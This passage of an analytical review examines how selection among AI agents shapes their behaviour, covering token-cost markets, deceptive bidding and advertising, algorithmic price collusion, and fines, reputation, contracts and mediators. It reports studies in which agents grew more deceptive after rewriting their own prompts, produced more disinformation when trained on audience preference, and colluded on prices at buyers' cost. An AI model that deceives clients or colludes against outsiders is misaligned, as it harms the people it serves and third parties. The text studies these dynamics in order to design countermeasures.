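Accuracy fell in the market that charged for tokens, even though nobody rewarded wrong answers, because accuracy and token use are *correlated traits*. Such traits tend to occur together, so selection on one also changes the other. A model that writes out its working uses more tokens and makes fewer mistakes. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82. If copies inherited both traits perfectly, selection that lowered average token use by one standard deviation should lower accuracy by about 0.82 standard deviations.

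The surviving prompts in that market included "You are a silent calculator" and instructions to show no reasoning. In eight of the ten runs, every agent at the end descended from a single original prompt. This never happened in the runs without selection, even though agents were replaced at almost the same rate.

The market without selection also provides the control that the donor game lacked. Accuracy rose there from 38% to 67%, perhaps because Claude tends to make prompts more elaborate when asked to vary them. With only ten runs, the rise could also be chance. Final accuracy was 57 percentage points lower in the market that charged for tokens, so selection for low token spending was strong enough to overcome any such bias. In the market with fines, accuracy rose to 94%, 27 points above the control, so Claude's rewriting alone could account for part of that rise. That part is probably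 smaller than the control suggests, because the market with fines replaced agents less than half as often.

The harm in this experiment falls on customers, who would get wrong answers nine times out of ten. The agents do not interfere with one another's work, so the results are not direct evidence about rival principals. Customers would soon notice a calculator this bad, but Pilgrim and colleagues point out that buyers of other kinds of work often can't check it, or don't.

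On a shared service, selection for one trait could still favor another that is correlated with it. If the fastest assistants are usually the ones that flood the service with requests, users who select for speed will also select for flooding. But some assistants may be faster because they plan better and need fewer requests, in which case selecting for speed would reduce the load. Researchers would have to measure how speed correlates with the number of requests in real assistants before predicting how selection for speed would affect the load.

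### Deception in bids and advertisements

Two more experiments concern deception. An agent that wins a contract by exaggerating its abilities takes business from a rival principal whose agent was honest, and may leave the client with worse work.

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had agents bid for contracts in 50 scenarios. Each agent had a private description of what it could really do. GPT-4o played the client, who saw only the agents' public statements, and a separate GPT-4o auditor compared those statements with the private descriptions. After a session, an agent reviewed the session and rewrote its own instructions to do better.

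With instructions that didn't mention deception, the six models won 2–10% of contracts before the rewrite and 20–48% afterwards. The share of each model's turns that contained deception rose by 12–20 percentage points. GPT-5's share, for example, rose from 64% to 78%.

Ying and colleagues describe deception as an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that once it is common, rare alternatives can't displace it. Their experiment doesn't test this, because it had no population in which agents copied one another, and each agent rewrote its instructions only once. The agents were also often dishonest before the rewrite, making at least one false claim in 84–94% of sessions.

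The experiment is better evidence about how new variants arise. An agent that revises its own instructions to win tends to add deception, so a market that then copied the winners would have more deceptive variants to select from. Agents that Ying and colleagues steered towards honesty could also win. Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract when steered this way, although the auditor still found something deceptive in about 40% of its turns.

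El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied training selection. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. A model wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or news story. Twenty simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini, then chose between them, and training reinforced the message that most of them preferred. One version of the method also trained the model to predict the audience's comments. It had these effects on how often messages contained false or misleading content:

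| Content | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Disinformation in election statements | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

El and Zou also measured populist language and encouragement of unsafe behaviour, and report that harm increased in nine of ten comparisons, the exception being Llama's disinformation on social media. Their most striking figure, a 189% increase in disinformation, is Qwen's rise from a low base of 1.7% of posts to 4.8%.

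The gains in popularity were modest but also appeared with human participants, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). This doesn't show that false claims won them over. Under the simpler training method, misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose from 0.9% to 1.4% even though the trained model won only 50.1% of contests with the original. Some of the harm may therefore have come from fine-tuning in general. El and Zou compared trained models with untrained ones, and a further comparison with models trained on randomly chosen messages would help to separate the effect of fine-tuning itself from the effect of selecting messages.

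### Prior dispositions and the direction of selection

Models also differ before any selection. Li, Jia and Zhao (2025), in *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, placed 225 agents in a simulated city with nine districts, each with room for 50. Residents are most satisfied when their district is half full, but they prefer one that is 60% full to one that is 40% full. An agent that moves from the emptier district to the fuller one therefore benefits, but it makes both districts worse for everybody else.

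Agents running on o1-mini and o3-mini mostly put their own satisfaction first, though they became more altruistic when they shared a message board. Agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 tended to put the city first, even when this left them worse off. No agent copied another or died in this simulation, so selection can't explain the difference between models.

Differences like these can look like the result of selection. If a model wins customers because it is cheap, its disposition towards other people's agents spreads with it, whether considerate or harsh. Where there is a tipping point, dispositions also help determine which side of it a population starts on.

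The experiments do not show that selection generally favours harmful agents. When agents met repeatedly in pairs, selection usually worked against aggression, even if most agents started out aggressive. Frequent mistakes weakened this effect and in a few cases reversed it. In anonymous groups of 64, selection worked strongly against Collective users. These results support the view that the outcome depends on who meets whom. The large-group evidence is the most relevant to a shared service, but it comes from one team's simulation of three games, in which a simple formula stands in for real users' choices.

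The evidence that selection causes harmful side effects is more mixed. Selection clearly caused accuracy to collapse in Pilgrim and colleagues' market, where buyers paid for cheap answers without checking them. The bidding and advertising experiments show that trying to win can make models more deceptive, but neither shows deceptive agents displacing honest ones in a population.

How a model does in one game is also a poor guide to how it will do in another. GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four newer models in pairs, but in large groups its Selfish variant spread furthest in two of the three games. Testing it only in pairs would have given a developer little warning of that result.

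## When cooperation among agents harms outsiders

Cooperation in a social dilemma makes the members of a group better off, but it can make other people worse off. If the agents of rival sellers all refrain from cutting prices, the sellers earn more and their customers pay more. By contrast, when assistants limit their use of a shared service, they also shorten the wait for people who use it without an assistant.

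Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2007), in *Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, studied a market in which three firms make the same product at no cost and the price is 120 minus their total output. The buyers' gain is the most they would have been willing to pay minus what they do pay.

| Units made by each firm | Price | Sellers' total profit | Buyers' gain | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
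| 20, the best for the sellers as a group | 60 | 3,600 | 1,800 | 5,400 |
| 30, where no firm gains by changing its output alone | 30 | 2,700 | 4,050 | 6,750 |
| 40, where the price equals the cost | 0 | 0 | 7,200 | 7,200 |

The sellers face a social dilemma. If each makes 20 units, any one of them can raise its profit from 1,200 to 1,600 by making 40, which costs the other two 400 each. Making 20 units is therefore cooperation. If all three sellers make 20 instead of 30, they gain 900 together and the buyers lose 2,250. If one of them then defects by making 40, the buyers gain 1,400.

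### Programs that learn to keep prices high

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues tested whether simple learning programs would learn to collude on their own. Two programs repeatedly set prices for competing products using Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps a table that estimates how much each price is worth after each combination of prices from the previous round. With 15 prices, the table has 3,375 entries. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries a random one, and it updates an estimate after each round.

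The programs had no instructions to collude and could not send messages, yet their profits ended up 70–90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Prices are "competitive" here if neither seller could gain in a single round by changing its own price, and the monopoly level is the most that a single owner of both firms could earn. With typical settings, learning took about 850,000 rounds, or roughly 19 months at one price change a minute.

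When one program cut its price, the other did too, and both prices then gradually recovered. Calvano and colleagues interpreted this as punishment that makes undercutting unprofitable.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs. They also found high prices, about two-thirds of the way from competitive to monopoly levels, but they dispute that punishment explains them. A program usually reacted to a price rise in the same way as to a cut, which would be odd if the reaction were a punishment. A one-round cut didn't raise profit in 92% of pairs, but the best plan for deviating would have raised a program's profit by 17.5% on average. The programs missed these plans because they had stopped experimenting.

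Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then turned learning off and gave the programs partners from other pairs. Prices fell to 13% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. A firm that copied one of these programs into another market would therefore not get the high prices. In Lewontin's terms, collusion here has little heredity unless both partners spread together. Calvano and colleagues had tried a similar swap with learning left on. The new pairs partly recovered their high profits, but only after tens of thousands of rounds.

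Q-learning may also be a poor guide to real markets for other reasons. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review, finds little evidence that sellers use it widely. Most experiments also involve only two sellers, as *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) points out, and collusion is usually harder with more.

Some evidence comes from German petrol stations, where Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied the spread of pricing software. They found that margins rose only where all the local competitors had adopted the software, as Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. According to *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), the increase took a couple of years, about as long as human collusion took to develop in another study.

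### Language models as sellers

Language models can set prices without a long training period. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of GPT-4 agents in nearly the same market for 300 rounds at a time. Every agent had instructions to maximise its user's long-run profit. One version of the prompt added a warning not to undermine profitability, and another mentioned that charging less than the competitor usually means selling more.

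Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level, and the first, which might be called the cautious prompt, brought total profits close to the monopoly level. In this market, moving from competitive to monopoly prices raises the two sellers' combined profit by about 23 and costs buyers about 39.

Fish and colleagues also tested why the agents kept prices high. They went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's written plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, or about 9% of the gap between competitive and monopoly prices. This suggests the agents probably kept prices high partly to avoid price wars, though the replacement also erased the agent's other notes. In February 2026 they reran the cautious prompt with GPT-5.2. Prices averaged 1.79, compared with 1.47 under competition and 1.92 under monopoly.

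Keppo and colleagues argue that this kind of collusion depends on the sellers being alike. Their agents mostly ran on the open model DeepSeek-R1. "Patient" agents had instructions to maximise long-term profit, and "short-sighted" ones mainly pursued immediate profit.

| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with less access to its rival's past prices | 7% |
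| One language model, one Q-learning program | 2–8% |
| A larger and a smaller language model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences in model size hardly affected collusion, because the larger model led on price and the smaller one followed. The other conditions that make restraint difficult on the shared service protect buyers here, since collusion was weak when there were many sellers or when one seller knew too little about the other.

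Developers could also select for collusion without meaning to. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) had two GPT-5.2 agents share one prompt. After they played in four simulated markets, another language model read the records and rewrote the prompt to increase their combined profit, without telling them to collude. It did this three times. The final prompts included advice not to match the competitor's price exactly, and an earlier version recommended raising prices as the competitor's rose.

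The agents already charged more than the competitive price before any rewriting, and their total profit did not change significantly afterwards. But prices became steadier, and each agent's profit moved closer to its monopoly level (p = 0.03). This evidence is fairly weak because the experiment was small and profit was one of two measures tested. The design matters more than the size of the effect because both sellers always had the same prompt, so no version could spread by beating the other seller. The shared reward network in Wang and colleagues' experiment similarly removed selection within groups.

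### Imitation can break a cartel

Selection can also favour the buyers. Vega-Redondo (1997), in *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, studied firms that choose how much to make, copy whichever firm in their market earned the most, and occasionally experiment. If the firms have the same costs, in the long run they produce the amount at which price equals cost.

The three-firm market shows why:

1. Every firm makes 20 units and earns 1,200. One tries 21, which lowers the price to 59. It earns 1,239 and the others earn 1,180, so they copy it.
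2. Output keeps rising in this way until every firm makes 30 and earns 900. One then tries 31 and earns 899. It has hurt itself slightly, but the others now earn only 870, so they copy it anyway.
3. At 40 units each, the price is zero. A firm that cuts back to 39 raises the price to 1 and earns 39, but the others earn 40. It goes back to copying them.

The later increases are what Schaffer called spite, which in this case benefits the sellers' customers. The two-firm delegation example ended the same way.

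Apesteguia and colleagues showed that the proof fails if one firm has slightly lower fixed costs. That firm can cut its output a little and still earn the most, so the others copy the cut, and output can drift anywhere. But when 45 students played the game in groups of three for 60 rounds, giving one player a cost advantage made no noticeable difference. The students didn't know how profits were calculated, but they could see how much everyone had produced and earned. With or without the advantage, the most common choice was 40 units, and profits were about 40% below what the firms would have earned at 30 units each.

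*Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Schipper, 2001) extended Vega-Redondo's result to other games, including some in which players draw on a common resource. So copying the most successful player, which gives buyers low prices, can also make users exhaust a shared resource.

### What between-group selection rewards

Whether selection produces a cartel or low prices depends on whose profits people compare. If each seller copies the highest earner in its own market, selection acts within the group and pushes prices down. If somebody instead compares whole markets and copies the three sellers with the highest joint profit, selection favours the cartel output of 20 units each.

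Fish and colleagues tested two prompts for sellers, one cautious and one that mentioned undercutting. When the two sellers used different prompts, the one with the undercutting prompt earned more. But two cautious sellers together earned more than two undercutters. A seller who copied a more successful rival would spread the undercutting prompt. A software company that supplied both sellers and kept the prompt with the highest total profit would instead spread the cautious one, and customers would pay more.

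Stronger between-group selection favours whatever helps a group grow, which includes cooperation among its members but can also include taking from outsiders. In the models described earlier, a group's growth depended on its members' average payoff. If the members are sellers, that average doesn't include the buyers' losses, so stronger competition between groups of sellers only makes cartels spread faster.

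Groups can harm each other in the same way. Suppose two firms each run a fleet of ten assistants that play the public goods game among themselves. A fleet of cooperators earns 20 in total, and a fleet of defectors earns 0. Each fleet can also flood a website that both firms use, which adds 5 to its own total and subtracts 8 from the other fleet's.

A fleet that cooperates internally and floods the website earns 25 if the other fleet leaves the website alone. The other fleet then earns at most 12. If successful fleets replace unsuccessful ones, internal cooperation and flooding will both spread. Once every fleet does both, each earns 17. That is more than the 0 a fleet of defectors would earn even without any flooding, but less than the 20 each would earn if none of them flooded the website. Flooding also harms people who use the website without an assistant.

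Between-group selection could protect buyers if groups grew by attracting them. Suppose each group is an online marketplace, and buyers move to whichever offers the best deals. With the numbers from the three-firm market, buyers gain 4,050 where each seller makes 30 units and only 1,800 where sellers collude, so the colluding marketplace would shrink. This works only if buyers can compare marketplaces and move between them easily.

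### Testing a claim of collective harm

Anyone testing a claim that agents harm people collectively must first specify which people to count, what to compare the outcome with, and how to measure those people's welfare. Different choices can lead to opposite conclusions about the same event. The table shows the monetary effect of the three sellers cutting their output to 20 units each.

| People counted | Compared with | Change |
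|---|---|---|
| Sellers | 30 units each | +900 |
| Buyers | 30 units each | −2,250 |
| Everyone | 30 units each | −1,350 |
| Everyone | 40 units each | −1,800 |

Buyers are outsiders only if they have no agents in the market. If they use shopping agents to deal with the sellers' agents, they become part of the collective, and a price rise that would otherwise harm outsiders harms the collective.

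It is easy to overlook some of the outsiders harmed by cooperation among agents. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) simulated programs that set both prices and advertising bids. Under some conditions, sellers and consumers both did better than under full competition. This could happen if sellers stop bidding against each other for advertising and pass on some of the savings, but then the platform that sells the advertising would earn less. Fish and colleagues found a similar transfer in auctions, where one prompt led agents to bid well below what the item was worth to them, at the auctioneer's expense.

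The choice of baseline can change the measured size of a harm even when everyone agrees on who suffers it. In the simulated market where Pilgrim and colleagues charged agents for tokens, the loss of accuracy is about twice as large when measured against the market without selection as when measured against the starting level. Pricing studies usually use the competitive price as the baseline, which is already 47% above cost in the market that Calvano and colleagues used. Someone who thinks buyers are entitled to a price near cost would find harm in that market even without collusion.

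Adding up gains and losses in money treats a dollar as equally valuable to everyone. In the three-firm market, a person would prefer the cartel to each firm selling 30 units only if they gave the sellers' gains more than 2.5 times the weight of the buyers' losses. That weighting might be reasonable if the sellers were poor farmers and the buyers were rich companies, but anyone who uses it should say so.

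Many experiments on cooperation, including the large simulation by Willis and colleagues, count only the players' welfare. That is suitable when the players are users who share a service, but if they were sellers, a perfect cartel would get the highest possible score.

Researchers could test whether assistants that send requests to a shared service as fast as possible increase the average waiting time of all users, including those without assistants, compared with the same assistants under a limit on requests. They should also report the waiting time of people without assistants separately, because the overall average could improve while those people waited longer.

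## Which rules change what selection favours

Users will keep copying the assistants that serve them best, but rules can change which assistants those are. In a large public goods game, defectors spread because each gets a payoff 1 higher by defecting than by cooperating. A charge for defecting can cancel that gain, lasting names can let partners recognise and avoid defectors, and a contract can change the payoffs. Developers can also build restraint into the agents, though users may then switch to other agents.

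### Charges and liability

Suppose the operator of the shared service charges f for every defection. In a large group, cooperators earn 3x − 1 and defectors earn 3x − f, where x is the fraction of cooperators. The replicator equation becomes

dx/dt = (f − 1)x(1 − x)

Any charge f above 1 reverses selection so that it favours cooperators. At f = 1.5, cooperators grow from 10% to 90% of the population in about nine units of time. At f = 0.9, cooperators still die out, but ten times more slowly than without a charge.

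A charge can also be too high. Each defection reduces the other users' combined payoff by about 3, but someone with an urgent job might gain 4 by flooding the service. This user would pay a charge of 3 and go ahead, but a charge of 5 would deter them even though they would gain more than the others lose.

If the operator catches a fraction d of defections and fines each one F, the condition is dF > 1. If it catches 10% of defections, the fine must exceed 10. At 1%, the fine must exceed 100, which some users couldn't pay. If the operator catches 10% of defections but also mistakenly fines 2% of cooperators, the minimum rises from 10 to 12.5.

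Fines also select for evasion. With a fine of 15 and a 10% detection rate, an ordinary defector pays 1.5 on average and does worse than cooperators. A variant caught only 5% of the time pays 0.75, so it does better than cooperators by 0.25 and spreads.

An operator can avoid much of this by charging for every request above a limit, since counting requests is easier than judging them. But the operator has to know who sent each request, because a user who spreads requests over 50 accounts may stay under the limit on each. Large customers may also negotiate exemptions that small ones can't get.

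Liability works like a charge that a court imposes afterwards, with d as the chance that a victim identifies the culprit, sues and wins. It suits large, traceable harms, such as a crawler that costs one website thousands of dollars. On a service with a thousand users, each of the others loses only 0.003 from one defection, and nobody would sue over that. Hammond and colleagues also point out that legal liability for harms that no single AI system caused still has to be worked out.

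### Punishment by other agents

Agents could also fine one another. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this with groups of seven agents in a 15-round public goods game. Each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute. Contributions were multiplied by 1.6, and the members shared the result equally. Agents could join an institution without sanctions or one whose members could spend 1 token to reward another member with 1 token or fine them 3.

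In a group of seven, an agent gains about 15.4 tokens by keeping all 20 of its tokens instead of contributing them. If each of the other six spends one token to punish it, it loses 18, so contributing becomes the better choice. Rewarding it for contributing would take 16 tokens to have the same effect. The models still used rewards more often than punishments. No model used more than 0.88 punishments per reward, while people in an earlier experiment with this design used 1.66.

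| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Free riding (5 tokens or fewer) | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning (one run) | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
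| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |

The top four models sustained cooperation. The others are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem before answering, and o1-mini's contributions eventually fell to zero. But reasoning may not be the cause. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) found that newer models consistently defected in one-off social dilemmas whether or not they reasoned first.

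Punishment can reduce agents' earnings by more than cooperation raises them. At high reasoning, o3-mini agents contributed enough to earn about 47.5 tokens per round without punishment. They earned 37, less than the 40 that everyone gets when nobody contributes. GPT-4o used almost no punishment and earned the most.

Selection tends to remove even well-aimed punishment. An agent that contributes and punishes earns less than one that contributes and leaves the punishing to others, so users who copy high earners will copy the agent that doesn't punish. An operator that collects charges avoids this problem because it doesn't compete with its users' agents.

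### Identity and reputation

Lasting names raise assortment by letting agents refuse partners with bad records, but not if a defector can rename itself for free.

One way to stop defectors from escaping a bad reputation by changing names is to make new names expensive. Suppose that cooperators help each other and any stranger, and that news of a defector takes 50 encounters to spread. During that time a defector earns 3 per encounter and a cooperator earns 2, so the defector gains an extra 50 before it needs a new name. A new name must therefore cost more than 50 to make defection unprofitable. The same price would also make it expensive for one user to create a hundred agents that vouch for one another.

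A price of 50 for a name is trivial for an honest agent with 10,000 encounters ahead of it, but it shuts out an occasional user who expects to gain only 40 in total from 20 encounters. Established firms would therefore have a reason to lobby for expensive names. A refundable deposit would be fairer, though users would still have to find the money. Whoever issues the names, perhaps a platform or a bank, would also learn a lot about who deals with whom.

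The evidence that language models make good use of records of partners' past actions is mixed. Tewolde and colleagues measured cooperation on a scale where 0% is the payoff if everyone defects and 100% is the payoff if everyone cooperates. Six models averaged 7% with no mechanism, 32% when they could see a new partner's recent actions, and 23% when the records also covered the partner's earlier partners. The models cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history.

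Those agents had to play with whomever they met. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) reports that cooperation in public goods games rose from 19% to 85% when Fu and colleagues combined reputation with the freedom to cut links to defectors. The freedom to leave may matter as much as reputation. On a shared service, however, users can't cut their links to assistants that slow them down, and only the operator can exclude those assistants.

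### Contracts, shared rewards and mediators

A contract changes the payoffs with the agents' consent. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) let one agent propose payments that depend on what everyone does, and the contract takes effect only if all the others accept. In their example, a defector pays the other agent 1.5. If two agents play the pair game with b = 3 and c = 1 under this contract, a lone defector gets 1.5 and its partner gets 0.5. Mutual cooperation still gives each agent 2 and mutual defection 0, so each does better by cooperating whatever the other does.

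Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if contracts can be detailed enough and every agent can observe what happens, rational agents always reach the highest possible total reward. In their experiments with two to eight learning agents, those with contracts usually did much better than agents trained separately. In the game Cleanup, for example, contracts let agents give one another reward for removing waste from the river.

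The proof implies that the proposer can keep the entire gain, because the others will accept any contract that leaves them no worse off than having none. In the pair game, the proposer could end up with 4 and its partner with 0. Letting several agents make proposals removes the guarantee of the best total, though it might seem fairer.

Large groups also struggle to get everyone to sign an agreement. If nine of ten assistants in the public goods game agree to cooperate and one stays out, the outsider earns 2.7 instead of the 2 it would get by joining. Requiring everyone's consent removes this incentive to stay out but lets any user block the agreement. Even if each of a thousand users accepts with a probability of 99.9%, all of them accept only 37% of the time. An operator could instead make signing a condition of using the service.

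In a simpler contract, agents share their rewards. In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) calculate how much of its own reward each agent can keep while still having a reason to cooperate. In the pair game, each can keep just under three-quarters. At exactly three-quarters, an agent that cooperates breaks even, because it loses 3/4 of the cost of 1 and gains 1/4 of its partner's benefit of 3.

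In the public goods game, the same reasoning limits the share of its own rewards that each agent can keep to 3/n. With ten assistants, each can keep almost 30%, but with a thousand, each can keep only 0.3%. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) extends the measure to games that unfold over time, where the share can fall as low as 1/n, which is complete pooling. Agents can keep more if each shares only with those that affect it, but on an anonymous service every agent affects every other. People also can't transfer the waiting time they save, so they would have to pay in money.

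In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), pairs of identical language models crossed a small board on which each often needed the other to pay for some of its moves. Without contracts, the models failed to make 32% of the payments they had promised. The share ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. Contracts that the models negotiated and a program enforced raised the pair's total from 77% to 89% of the maximum.

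Contracts in ordinary language could be worse than none. On boards where both agents needed help, both reached the goal 61% of the time without a contract, 79% with a programmed contract and 46% with one in ordinary language. Wyse and colleagues found that agents with ordinary-language contracts relied on them too heavily and arranged too few further trades. When one agent was in a stronger position and the contract transferred points, in 39% of cases only one side received anything.

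Agents can also hand their decision to a *mediator*, a neutral program whose plan everyone knows in advance. In the pair game, the mediator might cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and defect for an agent that delegates alone. Delegating then never gives a lower payoff than defecting, and it gives 2 instead of 0 when the other agent also delegates.

Ng and Shen tested mediation and other mechanisms in a market of 18 DeepSeek-V3 agents that bartered three goods and could take a partner's goods without delivering their own. Mediation held up best as hostile agents joined. They then rewrote the hostile agents' prompts several times to make the attacks more damaging. The most effective version cut the honest agents' gains by 13.3%, but the market did not collapse. The result depends on a mediator that nobody can bribe or take over. A company that ran the mediator in a real market could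 favour its own customers.

Contracts and mediators work just as well for a cartel. The three sellers in the previous section could hold output at 20 units each by agreeing to fine any defector more than the 400 it would gain. A court can refuse to enforce such an agreement, but a contract that runs as a program doesn't need a court. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their mechanisms could support this kind of collusion.

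### Developers' rules and users who switch

Contracts can't cover every situation. According to Ng and Shen, Huang and colleagues proved in 2026 that when contracts are incomplete, no mechanism can fully close the gap between self-interested play and the best result for the group, but agents that care about the group can. Developers therefore have a role in closing the gap, because they shape how agents behave where no contract applies.

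Some developers publish the rules they want their models to follow, as Anthropic does in its constitution and OpenAI does in its Model Spec. A rule against harming people other than the user has the same effect as putting the weight s on other people's rewards in training, provided the model follows the rule even when its user would gain from breaking it. The developer has to write the rule, train the model to follow it and accept losing some customers.

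How many users a restrained assistant loses depends on what else it offers. Suppose restraint leaves a user 0.7 worse off per task, but the assistant's better work is worth an extra 1. Its users are still 0.3 ahead, so it spreads. If a rival without the rule narrows the quality gap to 0.5, the restrained assistant falls 0.2 behind and starts to lose users. A developer with a clear lead can therefore restrain its assistant more without losing users than one in a close race can, and may have to give up some of that restraint as rivals catch up.

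The 512-user simulation by Willis and colleagues gives some indirect evidence that selection favours restraint more in small groups. Users could switch freely between Gemini's fairly restrained Selfish variant and GPT-5.4 Mini's harsher one. In the public goods game, the Gemini variant ended up with 27% of users and the GPT variant with 9% in groups of four, but with 16% and 65% in groups of 64.

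Those models differed in disposition, and neither was following a published rule. Willis and colleagues say that researchers still need to test whether training models to be more prosocial, or giving them default instructions that mention collective welfare, would change the outcome of selection.

A rule that all developers had to follow would leave users with fewer unrestrained agents to switch to. Some would remain, because anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public. Large developers might also support requirements that they can meet easily and small competitors can't.

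### Testing groups before release

Hammond and colleagues observed in 2025 that developers build and test AI systems in isolation. Willis and colleagues instead propose measuring how a whole group's welfare changes as the share of agents instructed to act selfishly grows.

Researchers mixed each model's Collective and Selfish strategies in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256, and sampled 200 groups for every mix. In the public goods game, welfare collapsed for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini when the Selfish share reached about 60%. It did not collapse for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

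No model was the safest in every game. In the collective risk game, Claude groups did well with about 40% Collective strategies, while Gemini groups needed about 50%. In the game with a common stock, Gemini groups of four did well with any mix of strategies. A developer that tested only small groups would have missed that Gemini groups of 64 reached only half of the possible welfare, even when every strategy was Collective.

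The test takes little compute because a model writes its strategies once and ordinary code then plays the games. Developers could run it themselves, but they have little reason to publish bad results, so a regulator or a large platform might have to require it. They could also tune their models to the games in the test. Because each group contains only one model, a good score doesn't show how the model would fare among rivals, or whether users would keep it.

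### Whether rules only move the pressure

A sceptic could object that rules only redirect selection pressure. Fines favour agents that hide what they do, expensive names favour firms that can afford many, and a charge on one service sends aggressive assistants to another. On this view, agents that get around the rules should eventually dominate, because people keep copying whatever works.

The best reply is that changing what selection favours can be enough, because selection will spread cooperation if cooperation earns higher payoffs. Tewolde and colleagues tested this by starting with equal shares of their six models and running the replicator equation for 1,000 steps. The table shows average payoffs on the same scale as before.

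| Mechanism | Before selection | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Selection worsened outcomes without a mechanism and greatly improved them with one. When mechanisms were in place, models that used them to cooperate outcompeted models that handled them badly, such as GPT-4o.

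This result is a counterexample to the claim that selection always works against cooperation, but it only partly resolves the worry about evasion. The population consisted of six fixed models, so no new variant specialised in getting around the rules could appear. The games had two or three players, and the software enforced every contract perfectly. Ng and Shen's attackers come closer to testing evasion because their prompts improved from one version to the next, but they attacked only mediation.

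A rule holds only as long as agents that evade it do worse than agents that comply. In the earlier example, the operator could respond to the variant it catches only 5% of the time by raising the fine from 15 to more than 20, or by improving detection. It would have to keep making such changes as new variants appeared, much as email providers keep updating their spam filters.

Operators have a reason to stop flooding, because doing so makes their service more useful to its customers, while a user who shows restraint alone loses by it. If a charge drives aggressive assistants to a competing service, that service has a reason to copy the charge, so the rule can spread. Members of a sellers' cartel have no similar reason to protect buyers, so rules for such cases have to come from someone who answers to the people harmed, such as a competition authority.
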